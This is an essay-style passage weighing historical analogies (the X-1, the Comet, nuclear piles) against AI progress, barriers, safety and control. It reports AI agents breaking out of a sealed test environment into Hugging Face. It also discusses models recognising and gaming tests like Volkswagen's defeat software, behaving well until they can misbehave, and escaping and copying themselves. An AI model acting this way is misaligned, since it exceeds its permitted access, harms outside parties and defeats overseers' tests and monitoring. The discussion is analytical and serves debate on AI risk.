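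In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula stops giving a finite answer, and some writers on AI have borrowed the word. The futurist Ray Kurzweil popularised a version in which, as Fortune (2026) describes it, machine intelligence overtakes humanity in an unmistakable break and technological progress becomes impossible to predict. Others use the term more loosely. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity," according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

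In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to the growth of the world's population and forecast that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That day has now passed, and a little over eight billion people are alive. The curve did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children.

If a model of AI progress reaches infinity on some date, it has probably left something out too, such as the time experiments take or the supply of electricity. This is a reason to distrust the date, but not to expect a smooth transition, since drag near Mach 1 rose steeply enough to kill people even though it stayed finite.

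### How the X-1 crossed the line

The two organisations behind the X-1 disagreed about how to reach Mach 1. NACA wanted a jet that would take off from the ground, carry a heavy load of instruments and approach the speed of sound gradually over many flights. The Army wanted a rocket plane that would go supersonic early in its test programme, to show that it could be done. The Army was paying, so the X-1 was built with a rocket engine, and a bomber carried it up and released it in the air.

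In practice, the X-1 program approached the speed of sound in small steps. Bell's pilots made 21 flights below the speed of sound before handing the plane over. NACA engineers planned each research flight in detail and assessed the measurements afterwards, according to NASA. Yeager's first powered flight, in late August 1947, reached about Mach 0.85, the limit of the wind-tunnel data. Later flights increased the speed by a few hundredths of a Mach number at a time.

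At about Mach 0.94 Yeager pulled back on the controls and the nose did not respond, because a shock wave on the tail had made the elevator useless. The elevator is the hinged rear part of the tail, which a pilot uses to raise or lower the nose. But Bell had built the X-1 so that its whole horizontal tail could tilt in flight, and Jack Ridley, the project's engineer, worked out that Yeager could control the aircraft with small changes in that angle. *Selected Examples of NACA/NASA Supersonic Flight Research* (Saltzman and Ayers, 1995) discusses the adjustable tail among the answers to the early barriers to supersonic flight. British engineers had reached a similar solution for their own supersonic project, the Miles M.52. They tested its all-moving tail in a wind tunnel at Mach 0.86 in 1944, according to New World Encyclopedia's *Sound barrier*, but the government cancelled the aircraft before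 it flew.

On 14 October Yeager shut down two of the rocket's four chambers and tested the controls at about Mach 0.95. After levelling off, he fired one of the two again. The Mach meter needle moved steadily to 1.02, paused, then jumped to 1.06, about 700 miles per hour at 43,000 feet. The flight was smooth, without the violent shaking some engineers had feared.

The small steps mattered because they let Yeager treat the loss of control at Mach 0.94 as a warning. He could shut off the rocket and slow down, which Virden could not do in a steep dive. The backup controls mattered just as much, because Yeager could have done little with the warning if he had no other way to steer.

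The X-1's engineers also had much less theory than Fermi did. They understood in general terms why the airflow broke down, but nobody could solve the equations for flight near Mach 1 until the 1970s, when computers became powerful enough. This supports the optimistic comparison, because it shows that people can sometimes cross a threshold safely without a full theory of it, if they can measure what is happening and turn back.

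### Walls in the path of AI

People have said more than once that AI was hitting a wall. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an article called "Deep learning is hitting a wall" in March 2022, a year before GPT-4 came out. The claim became much more popular in late 2024. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, said then that gains from scaling up pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, had levelled off. In December, Willison (2024) described a new dominant narrative that this kind of scaling was dead and that progress would come from giving models more computing power while they work on an answer.

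Marcus returned to the argument in Fortune (2025), with support from within the industry. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said that scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power, are "not physical laws". That is a fair warning to anyone who assumes the trend must continue, and equally to anyone who uses the same formulas to predict a wall.

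In *The wall confronting large language models*, Coveney and Succi (2025) argue from the scaling laws that it is impractical to make language models reliable enough for science, because errors fall very slowly as computing power grows. If the error is proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.1, for example, developers need ten billion times as much computing power to cut it to a tenth. That requirement is very large but finite, and the arithmetic is sound as long as developers keep using the methods that the formula describes.

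They did not. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that in late August 2026 OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that they solved it within 88 hours. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that followed in November came with about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Such a checker largely gets round the wall that Coveney and Succi describe, because the model can make many mistakes and the checker will reject them. Much scientific work has no such checker, so their argument may hold up better there.

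Pre-training was also still improving models. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of how well its models predict text, with lower scores being better. Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Models below 0.8 brought major changes in mathematics and cybersecurity, and at about 0.76 they were regularly producing pioneering results on open mathematical problems. The score has therefore fallen nearly twice as far since GPT-4 as it did between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although the later drop took longer.

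The people who saw a slowdown in 2024 may have been right. Sutskever spoke of a return to an "age of wonder and discovery", not the end of progress. The mistake was to treat a period of poor returns from one method as a limit on the whole field, much as newspapers in 1935 treated Hilton's steep curve as a barrier.

The optimistic comparison did well on this test, but one success does not mean that every barrier falls. People remember the sound barrier partly because it gave way. In 1961 an article in *Analog* magazine extrapolated the historical rise in top speeds to faster-than-light travel by 1982. That barrier has held because a well-tested physical theory rules out crossing it. It is therefore useful to ask whether a supposed barrier rests on a law of this kind.

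In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, the computer security researcher Carlini similarly questions the comparison between pursuing human-level AI and building a tower to the moon. Physical laws explain why the tower must fail, but nobody has found a comparable law for language models. Carlini now says "I was wrong. I have changed my mind" about having once thought these models were toys with no practical use.

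Sceptics still argue the point. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, accepts that AI has gone from grade-school mathematics to Navier-Stokes in about three years, but argues that the more one knows, the harder it becomes to learn more. That may well be true, but it would only slow progress, whereas a barrier would stop it at a particular point.

### Where the comparison misleads

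Yeager knew exactly where the threshold was. Newton's 1687 calculation of the speed of sound was about 15% too low, but physicists had the right formula by the early nineteenth century. When American experts met in 1943 to choose a standard figure, the figures they considered differed by less than one foot per second. A dial in the X-1's cockpit showed how close the plane was to the speed of sound.

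AI developers have no such number. Clark's summary of a strategy paper from the research organisation RAND lists five main uncertainties, the first of which is how close AI is to becoming so dangerous that its benefits no longer justify the risks. Pachocki has suggested that the industry could set a shared limit using perplexity, its measure of text prediction. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the proposal came as news of AI speeding up AI research was alarming many people in the industry. Perplexity could work a little like the dial in the X-1, but nobody knows which reading corresponds to Mach 1. Pachocki thinks abilities may jump again between 0.68 and 0.70. Huxiu also points out that figures from different companies are not comparable.

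Supersonic speeds were also familiar before piloted aircraft reached them. Bullets, propeller tips and rockets had all exceeded Mach 1, and engineers had a working theory of supersonic flight. But no one has observed a superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on what might follow human-level AI, warns that intuitions based on human intelligence often fail for more advanced systems.

Even in aviation, engineers did not fully understand what would happen beyond the speed of sound. Long, heavy aircraft with short wings were prone to inertial coupling, in which a quick roll throws the aircraft violently off course. It nearly killed Yeager in 1953, at more than twice the speed of sound. In 1956 it killed Milburn Apt in the X-2, minutes after he became the first person to pass Mach 3. Engineers had studied supersonic motion with bullets and rockets for decades and still met surprises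 like these, so AI developers should expect more of them.

These failures killed pilots, but other people could still learn from them and try again. Stack could work out what was wrong with the P-38 because the losses were small and the evidence survived. Whether AI developers can learn in the same way depends on how bad the first serious failure is. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, nobody would be left to try again. The history of flight is much more reassuring to someone who expects early failures to be limited.

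The most important difference is control. For a piloted aircraft, going faster and staying in control were largely the same problem, because a pilot who lost control at Mach 0.94 could not go on to reach Mach 1.06. AI systems can become more capable while people get worse at controlling them, so developers can make progress without solving the control problem first. In this respect an advanced AI system may be closer to the V-2, a rocket that went supersonic with no one on board, than to the piloted X-1. The record of failed predictions of barriers is therefore good evidence that AI will keep improving, but not that people will be able to control it.

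### After the crossing

Air forces soon made supersonic fighters routine after Yeager's flight, but passengers benefited much less. On 5 June 1963 President John F. Kennedy committed the United States to developing a supersonic airliner. The country rejected the idea after years of development and controversy, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. Britain and France built Concorde. It began carrying passengers in 1976 and could fly from New York to London in under three hours, but sonic booms and high costs led to its retirement in 2003, according to *NASA's X-59 plane goes supersonic for the first time* (Bartels, 2026).

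Engineers learned to fly faster than sound, but supersonic flight remained expensive and loud. AI could face similar limits if its most capable systems cost too much to run or if the public refuses to accept them. But the comparison is weak here, because airlines had to buy and fuel each Concorde, whereas a company can copy a finished model almost for free. AI also came into wide use before people agreed on which threshold would be its equivalent of the speed of sound.

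NASA is still trying to reduce the noise. Its experimental X-59, which has a very long nose to spread out the shock waves, first flew supersonic on 5 June 2026, 63 years after Kennedy's speech. It reached 713 miles per hour at 43,400 feet, almost the same speed and height as Yeager in 1947. NASA plans to fly it over towns in the last phase of testing and ask residents what they think of the sound.

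## The view that safety grows with use, as in aviation

Flying was once very dangerous and is now one of the safest ways to travel, though nobody solved the whole problem of flight safety in advance. Yann LeCun expects AI to become safe in much the same way. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. He was Meta's chief AI scientist before founding the company AMI Labs.

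LeCun's comparison has changed over the years. In an early version, quoted in Muehlhauser's *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (2016), he wrote that a robot takeover would require many stupid engineering mistakes, like building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off. By June 2023, he was comparing AI safety to making turbojets (the engines of early jet aircraft) safe in the 1930s, according to Tech Newsday's *AI godfather refute fears of AI world dominance* (2023).

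*Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety* gives the fullest version of this argument. LeCun says that worrying now about the alignment of superhuman AI (whether it will act as people intend) is like worrying about turbojet safety in 1920, 17 years before anyone ran a working turbojet. He expects "iterative refinement", as with cars and planes, in which mistakes may hurt some people but "will not wipe out humanity". Until somebody has a "semi credible design", he thinks the debate is as pointless as one about the sex of angels.

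Yann LeCun used the comparison in a 2023 TIME interview, *Yann LeCun*, to answer Yudkowsky's warning that a slightly flawed superintelligence would escape human control as soon as someone turned it on. LeCun said this was like planning in 1960 to build the first transatlantic jet, put a thousand people in it without testing it, and hope it didn't blow up. "Of course, that would be stupid," he said. He argued that airliners became safe through decades of careful engineering. TIME added an editor's note that this process of trial and error had killed thousands of passengers.

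LeCun went further in Seoul on 12 October 2026, arguing that the danger is small and not only, as in the 1920 version, that it is too early to discuss. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports him saying that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He also said that AI develops gradually across many fields, so an AI with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear and rule humanity.

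The argument depends on four premises:

1. Engineers need a design before they can do useful safety work.
2. Development is gradual, so each version resembles one that people already understand.
3. Failures are local, and engineers learn from them.
4. Builders have good reason to fix the faults they find.

### What aviation achieved

The accident record is the best evidence for LeCun's view. The University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) dates the first aeroplane accident to 1903, on the day of the Wright brothers' first powered flights, and the first death to 1908. More than 89,000 accidents have followed, yet the risk of dying as a passenger on a US airline is now less than 1 in 98 million.

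Arnold Barnett, who studies aviation safety at MIT, has measured the risk worldwide by counting how many times passengers boarded a flight for each passenger death:

| Period | Boardings per passenger death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of about 39, which means that it halved roughly every nine years.

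The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, shows how engineers learned from crashes. It began carrying passengers in 1952. In January and April 1954, two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean, killing all 56 people aboard. Britain grounded the fleet. Government engineers put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the cabin pressure to simulate repeated flights. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, the metal split near the corner of a window. The cause was fatigue, in which repeated stress slowly cracks a metal part that could bear the same stress once.

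Aircraft makers in other countries used the findings too. In October 1958 a redesigned Comet carried the first paying jet passengers across the Atlantic. Its builders had tested it thoroughly, as LeCun would expect, but they had learned part of what they knew from the two crashes.

### AI as normal technology

In 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a fuller version of this position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in control. They don't expect AI to stop improving, but they argue that its benefits and risks come mainly from putting it to use, and that people are slow to do this where mistakes could do serious harm.

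One of their examples is a tool from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signs it relied on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which would not be known in time for an early warning. Self-driving cars are another example. Better software let the cars drive in harder conditions, where they collected data that improved the software further. But this took more than two decades, because safety limited how much developers could expand those conditions in each round.

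Narayanan and Kapoor think the same caution would catch a badly designed AI early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, they argue, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend safeguards such as monitoring, automatic shut-offs and giving each system access only to what it needs.

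They think nuclear power is a better comparison than nuclear weapons, though they leave military AI out of their analysis. A country that runs unsafe reactors suffers most of the harm itself, so states never raced to build reactors the way they raced to build bombs.

### The missing design

The premise about design has aged worst. In May 2024, LeCun dismissed the urgent search for ways to control superhuman AI because nobody yet had even "a hint of a design" for a machine that could outthink a house cat, according to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*. Since then, OpenAI's agents have solved the Navier-Stokes problem, as Semafor reported, and other AI systems have helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. These systems may still lack some abilities, but engineers now have powerful designs to work on.

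LeCun replies that current AI systems are the wrong designs. In April 2026 he told an audience that large language models "fool us into thinking they are smart", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he says that a few conceptual breakthroughs are needed first, because current systems don't understand the physical world or plan well. He may be right, in which case studying current systems may teach us little about later ones, just as an engineer in 1920 would have learned little about turbojets from studying piston engines.

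But LeCun said in Seoul that current AI mostly replays what humans already know, except in mathematics and software. AI research consists largely of those two things, so systems that understand the physical world no better than a cat could still help find the design he is waiting for. Once that design arrives, there might be much less time for safety work than in aviation, where the first jet airliner came 15 years after the first turbojet.

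Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that a product can be available long before people rely on it. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. That is a good reason to expect slow change in hospitals or law firms, but it is less reassuring about AI companies, which adopted AI coding tools very quickly and use them to build the next models. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to their essay, rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that AI progress has strict speed limits.

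Using the 1920 comparison to reassure people is also a problem, because if nobody can judge a machine's dangers before it has a design, nobody can judge that it will be safe either. LeCun calls it "extremely premature" to call the problem unsolvable, but by the same reasoning it is premature to say that mistakes will not wipe out humanity.

### Whether failures stay local

An air crash can kill only the people aboard and those it hits, a limit set by the aircraft's size rather than its engineers' skill. AI has no such limit, because one model can run as many thousands of copies at once, all with the same faults. Airliners of the same type also share faults, but officials can ground them, and a grounded aircraft cannot copy itself or resist.

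In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to stay inside a sealed test environment, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable" in an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. In his view the agents did exactly what people had asked, and the environment was "leaky and horribly designed". An article from the University of Sydney also attributes the break-in to OpenAI's poor security rather than an emerging superintelligence.

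This explanation is plausible, and engineers can learn from the break-in. But the Knight First Amendment Institute essay defines misalignment as a system doing what it was commanded to do when the command doesn't match what people meant. LeCun's description closely fits that definition. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected tests to catch such behaviour, but here the test itself harmed an outside company, before the agents were in ordinary use.

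People learn slowly from some failures because the causes are hard to trace. Investigators can recover a crashed aircraft and find the part that failed, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that researchers still disagree about the harms of social media. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that some harms from chatbots surprised most observers, including "AI psychosis", in which flattering chatbots feed people's delusions.

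Aviation also had a very large number of flights to learn from. If a system has run n times without failing, we can be 95% confident, by a common statistical rule, that its risk of failure is below about 3/n per run. Showing that the risk is below one in a million therefore takes about three million runs without a failure. The world's airlines make that many flights in roughly a month. For an AI failure that would kill everyone, such a record could come only from weaker systems, and it would be useful only if stronger systems behaved the same way.

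Narayanan and Kapoor consider this kind of catastrophe a "speculative risk", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They acknowledge that an AI agent might escape and copy itself even if its owner were small and obscure. They would rely mainly on defences outside the AI, such as better computer security, which would also help against human criminals. Such defences would limit many failures, but the two sides dispute whether they could hold back an AI far more capable than the defenders.

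### Machines that pass the wrong test

Refining an engine requires tests that show how it will behave in use. The Comet's makers had tested for fatigue, and a section of the cabin had survived more than 16,000 pressure cycles, but the two aircraft lost in 1954 had made only about 1,290 and 900 flights. The makers had earlier put the test section under twice the normal pressure. This unintentionally strengthened the metal where cracks would otherwise have started, making the section tougher than the aircraft they were selling.

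Unlike the Comet's makers, who were misled by accident, Volkswagen designed its diesel cars to mislead regulators. In 2015 US regulators accused the company of installing software that detected an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Researchers had found the excess pollution by measuring it on the road.

Volkswagen's engineers had to write that software, but an AI model might learn similar behaviour without anyone intending it. Models already sometimes produce text saying that they seem to be in a test. If developers train a model that failed a test until it passes, they may fix the fault or teach the model to recognise the test, and they cannot tell which from the score alone.

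Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers can inspect a model's internals, use other AI systems to detect deception, and monitor the model after release, much as the researchers measured Volkswagens on the road. These are real advantages, although Narayanan and Kapoor concede that inspection helps only as much as the model's design and the available tools allow. Monitoring ordinary use could also miss a system that behaves well until it gets a rare chance to misbehave.

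LeCun wants to avoid the problem with a different kind of AI. He told TIME that developers could hard-wire objectives so that the system "by construction" could not produce an output that broke its guardrails. Someone would still have to write the guardrails, which he thinks is about as hard as writing laws for people. A commenter on *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety* objected that many laws are bad and that people break them all the time. LeCun's system is meant to be unable to break its rules, so bad rules are the more serious worry. Until someone builds a highly capable system of this kind, any claim that it is safe is also about a machine whose design isn't finished.

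### Regulators as well as engineers

LeCun has also used aviation to argue against regulating AI too early. According to CoinGeek's *Fear of AI becoming threat to humanity is preposterous*, he compared it to regulating jet airlines in the mid-1920s. But the US began regulating aviation at about that time, which weakens his argument. Under the Air Commerce Act of 1926, federal officials began to license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents, so the country had decades of experience with aviation rules by the time jet airliners arrived.

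The Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists early aviation among the industries where companies competed by cutting corners on safety. Customers could not easily tell which companies were safe, so careless companies did not bear the full consequences of their accidents until regulation made them. Narayanan and Kapoor believe the market often encourages safety as well. They point to self-driving cars, where Waymo had a strong safety record and succeeded, while Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind.

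Even a company with strong reasons to fix a fault may not do so in time. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 after an automatic system repeatedly pushed its nose down. Boeing had a great deal of money and its reputation at stake, but a second MAX crashed in March 2019 for much the same reason. The two crashes killed 346 people, and the aircraft stopped flying worldwide only when regulators grounded it.

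Flying became safe through reporting as well as rules. Pilots and other staff report their own mistakes, and analysts search the reports for signs of the next accident. The University of North Dakota article stresses that people might not report problems without a guarantee of anonymity. The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* (2022) proposes a similar confidential database for AI. Such measures would fit well with LeCun's condition in Seoul that AI needs proper safety standards, though that condition leaves open who should set the standards and when.

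Narayanan has since clarified the limits of his position. In a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he said that the normal technology framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He still doubted that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In September, he wrote that the need for human involvement slows AI research but also keeps people in control, and that people could lose that control if self-improvement became fully closed-loop.

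He now considers such a closed loop a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. This is a change of emphasis from the 2025 essay, which held that regulators were mostly right to focus on how people use AI rather than on how companies develop it. A closed loop could run inside a single company, before its models had any customers to learn from.

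## The view that such comparisons prove nothing, and the case for using them anyway

Nuclear piles, supersonic aircraft and airliners each resemble AI in some respects, but people who reason from them expect very different things of AI. Some sceptics conclude that past technologies are not a reliable guide to AI, and that people should argue from evidence about AI itself. Others agree that the comparisons are weak but doubt that anyone can do without them.

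### When an explanation passes for an argument

Sceptics object when an audience takes an analogy as a reason to believe a conclusion. They have little against using analogies to explain an unfamiliar idea or to show what somebody expects to happen.

Suppose somebody compares advanced AI to a baby chimpanzee that a family raises at home. It is charming at first but may maul its owner as an adult. The comparison shows that good treatment doesn't guarantee good behaviour, but it doesn't show that AI is likely to turn on people, because nothing about AI determined the choice of animal, and a golden retriever would have suggested the opposite conclusion.

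The comparison with a nuclear pile has the same limit. It shows that smooth progress doesn't rule out a sudden change, but not that a sudden change in AI research is likely.

Analogies also bring in unstated assumptions. The word "alien" suggests a mind that shares no history with us, but today's AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Listeners may think they have a model of AI detailed enough to make predictions, when no such model exists.

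*Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023), a post on the computer science blog Windows on Theory, objects to several metaphors, including the "stochastic parrot", which describes language models as systems that stitch together word sequences from their training data without reference to meaning. The largest version of GPT-3 had about 13 times as many parameters as a smaller version, but it was only slightly better at this kind of imitation. It gave the correct next token (a word or part of a word) a probability of roughly 17.7%, compared with 14%. But its accuracy at subtracting three-digit numbers was 94.2%, compared with 9.2%. Somebody who thought of both models as parrots would have had no reason to expect such a small gain in prediction to come with such a large gain in subtraction.

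The blog post also criticises the idea of AI as a new species that would dominate us as we dominate chimpanzees, an idea that resembles Yudkowsky and Soares's argument from brain size. The post objects that intelligence consists of many skills, which improved together in human evolution but need not do so in AI. Even top mathematicians have different strengths and weaknesses and cannot be ranked in a single order. This objection is a good reason to expect AI to surpass people in different skills at different times. It is less reassuring about recursive self-improvement, which might need only the skills of an AI researcher.

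The author's own favourite metaphor, which compares training neural networks to human learning, was no better as a guide. It suggests that models should benefit greatly from starting with easy material and moving on to harder things, as children do at school, but the author had yet to see a convincing demonstration of this.

Windows on Theory recommends narrower statements of the form "This aspect of AI is like X", which would improve most threshold analogies. For example, "AI is like a nuclear pile" is too vague to test, but people can check the claim that AI research is like a nuclear pile in that its output feeds back into it. The narrower claim also leaves open whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself.

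### The missing theory

In *Ways to think about AGI* (2024), the technology analyst Benedict Evans wrote that uncertainty may be why conversations about artificial general intelligence, or human-level AI, always seem to turn to analogies. If AI were like nuclear fission, he argued, people would know what to expect and what to do. But AI is software, and nobody knows whether it will become generally intelligent.

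Evans prefers to contrast AI with the Apollo programme, whose engineers had a theory of gravity, understood why rockets flew and knew how far away the Moon was. Isaac Newton could in principle have checked whether the Saturn rocket would get there. Evans wrote that nobody knows why language models work so well, how big they can get or how far they have to go.

This is right about Apollo, but the contrast with fission is less clear. Physicists could not forecast the critical point when they began their experiments with uranium and graphite, and Fermi could do so only after about 17 months of building and measuring. The lack of a theory of AI is therefore a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to know how near a threshold is, but it doesn't show that the threshold is far away.

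Evans also wrote that nobody could plot people and ChatGPT on a chart and draw a line to show when ChatGPT would catch up. METR's measurements of task length come close to such a chart. Forecasters can extend the trend, though nobody knows what task length would mark a threshold.

By default, Evans expects AI to follow the pattern of its earlier waves and become "just" more software and more automation. This forecast is also a comparison with the past, and it has no more theory behind it than the comparison with fission. Evans also warns against reasoning that because experts were wrong about one technology, they must be wrong about the next.

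### A belief in search of an analogy

In surveys of when AI will reach human level, the roboticist Rodney Brooks typically gives a date ten or twenty times further off than the next most pessimistic person. Around 2020 he published *An Analogy For The State Of AI* to justify this view, and admitted in it, "I started with the beliefs, and then found an analogy that works."

Brooks compares AI research from 1956 onwards to balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning to the engine that made powered flight possible. Aeroplanes transformed war, trade and travel, and he expects today's AI to be just as important. But he compares human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon. Better aeroplanes will never get there, because the journey requires rockets, which work on different principles.

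Brooks adds that nobody knows how strong the gravity is. If the Earth had twice its diameter and the same density, its surface gravity would be twice as strong, and today's chemical rockets probably couldn't put people into orbit. Engineers can calculate the difficulty with the standard rocket equation. The speed needed for orbit would double, which would square the ratio of a rocket's weight with fuel to its weight without it, from ten to a hundred, for example. Nobody has a similar equation for intelligence, which supports Evans's complaint.

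It also creates a problem for Brooks. He says that nobody can estimate how hard human-level AI will be, but also that we surely won't "fly there on winged aircraft". Aeroplanes can't reach the Moon because their wings and engines need air, which runs out. Brooks doesn't identify anything that deep learning needs and will run out of, so the analogy illustrates his pessimism but gives no reason to share it. Systems built with deep learning have since helped mathematicians prove new theorems. They may still fall short of people in other ways, but it has become harder to be sure that they are the wrong kind of machine.

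Finding an analogy after forming a belief isn't dishonest, and Brooks thinks his captures a real reason for unease, but an analogy found this way adds almost no evidence. Evidence multiplies the odds of a belief by how likely the evidence would be if the belief were true, divided by how likely it would be if the belief were false. Suppose Brooks had a 95% chance of finding a suitable comparison if human-level AI was a century away, and a 90% chance if it was a decade away. Finding one should then raise the odds of the longer wait by a factor of only about 1.06.

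### Fifty-five ways to describe AI

Anyone looking for a comparison has plenty to choose from. Matthijs Maas collected 55 in LawAI's *AI is Like…*, a review of AI metaphors and their effects on policy, including a brain, an alien, a slave, a pollutant and the new electricity. He sorted them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what people use it for, or what unintended effects it has.

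Few of the 55 have much to do with thresholds. Nuclear weapons appear as an example of a "critical strategic asset", which draws attention to arms races and the spread of the technology between states. Critical thresholds come up only where AI is described as a complex adaptive system, and barriers to progress only where it is described as a trick. Policy discussions that borrow from nuclear history are therefore often about rivalry between states, with little about whether AI research could become self-sustaining.

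Much of the review concerns law, where the choice of comparison can decide a case. Lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in war, and each comparison has different consequences for whether the weapons are legal. In lawsuits over AI image generators, plaintiffs called the software a sophisticated collage tool that stores compressed copies of artists' work. Some people replied that it stores no such copies, so it is more like an inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture.

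Maas argues that a metaphor can't really be "wrong", only more tenuous or less suitable for some purpose. That makes sense for courts, which often need a comparison to fit a new technology under an old rule. The argument works less well for forecasts. If somebody infers from the nuclear pile that AI progress will suddenly speed up by 2030, we can eventually check whether they were right.

In the review, Maas also warns that an analogy can make people think a technology has features it lacks, and that lawmakers may find a bad analogy hard to abandon once they have based rules on it. But Maas doesn't ask people to give up analogies, and doubts that they could.

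### Why sceptics use analogies too

The sceptics' own writing supports that doubt. Windows on Theory dismisses the "paperclip maximizer", an imagined AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips, by comparing it to a humanity that uses up all its coal, oil and gas. The author expects AIs to know better. But people have burned a great deal of fossil fuel while knowing the dangers, so the comparison is less reassuring than intended. Readers can see this weakness at once because the author made the comparison openly.

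Open analogies are easier to challenge than hidden ones. Suppose a writer avoids explicit comparisons but predicts that AI systems will grow up among us, learn our values and fill roles that people designed for them. Most readers will think of children, and will feel reassured because most children turn out well. The writer never said that AI resembles a child, so nothing prompts readers to ask whether it does, as the cruder claim "AI will be like a child" would have done.

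Even forecasts that seem to involve no comparison rely on one. Someone who calls a prediction a "straightforward extrapolation" is assuming that the future will resemble a particular stretch of the past. This may be a good assumption, but it needs a defence just as the nuclear comparison does.

Hidden analogies are a reason to be suspicious of forecasts that appear not to use any, but they don't make explicit analogies stronger. It is sensible to rank analogies below reference classes and models. An analogy relies on one or a few past cases, while a reference class is a whole set of cases that shows how often something happened. A model describes how the parts of a process produce the result, so people can test each part separately.

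Reference classes can degenerate into analogies when people disagree about which cases belong. An optimist may class AI with useful inventions, most of which did more good than harm, while a pessimist may class it with more capable species entering a new habitat, which has often gone badly for the native species. Each can keep answering the other's class with a new one, which is known as "reference class tennis". A class is more useful when it is harder to counter in this way, which is one attraction of trend data covering many technologies.

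The familiar thresholds make a poor reference class because people remember them for being crossed. Chicago Pile-1, the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the X-1 all worked. A fair sample would also include failures such as the faster-than-light travel that *Analog* magazine once forecast, and the many promising technologies that stopped improving.

Analogies are more useful as a first step towards a model. The nuclear pile suggests looking for a multiplication factor in AI research, by asking whether each improvement makes the next one easier to find. People can study that question without relying on the analogy. Even if the answer is no, the analogy will have been useful because it helped them find the right thing to measure.

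### "But AI is different"

Anyone who dislikes a comparison's conclusion can always reply that AI is different. AgentMa (2026) complains in *But AI is Different* that people who warn about AI use this reply to dismiss any precedent. In one example, someone points out that people have controlled other people by force for thousands of years, and the reply is that a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien than any person. In another, someone points out that computer supply limits AI research, and the reply is that a smart enough system would find a way around the limit.

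The post describes several reasons the claim is hard to refute. Its defenders can say that superintelligence belongs to no existing class of things, so no past record applies to it, or that enough intelligence can overcome any obstacle. And because nobody has specified the future system in detail, they can suppose it differs from past cases in whatever way supports their argument. AgentMa thinks this explains why well-informed people with the same facts can put the risk of catastrophe at anything from 1% to 50%.

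The complaint is fair when the only difference offered is that AI will be very powerful, but it is much weaker when someone names a particular difference and explains why it matters. For example, a grounded airliner can't copy itself, and a nuclear pile's output doesn't improve the pile's design. Those differences concern the features that made the older technologies manageable.

Evidence can also bear on some of these disputes, despite AgentMa's claim that no observation can. In the May 2026 post, AgentMa said that current systems showed no recursive self-improvement. Five months later, METR tentatively credited AI with most of the speed-up at Anthropic. That doesn't show that a smarter system could get round every limit, but observations like this should influence both sides.

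AgentMa also argues that people still disagree about the causes of events with full archives, such as the end of slavery or the internet's contribution to economic output, so they should do even worse at predicting an unprecedented machine by pure reasoning. This is a good reason for modesty, but explaining the past isn't always easier than predicting the future. Fermi predicted the behaviour of the first nuclear pile far more accurately than historians can weigh the causes of abolition, because the pile was a simple system he could measure.

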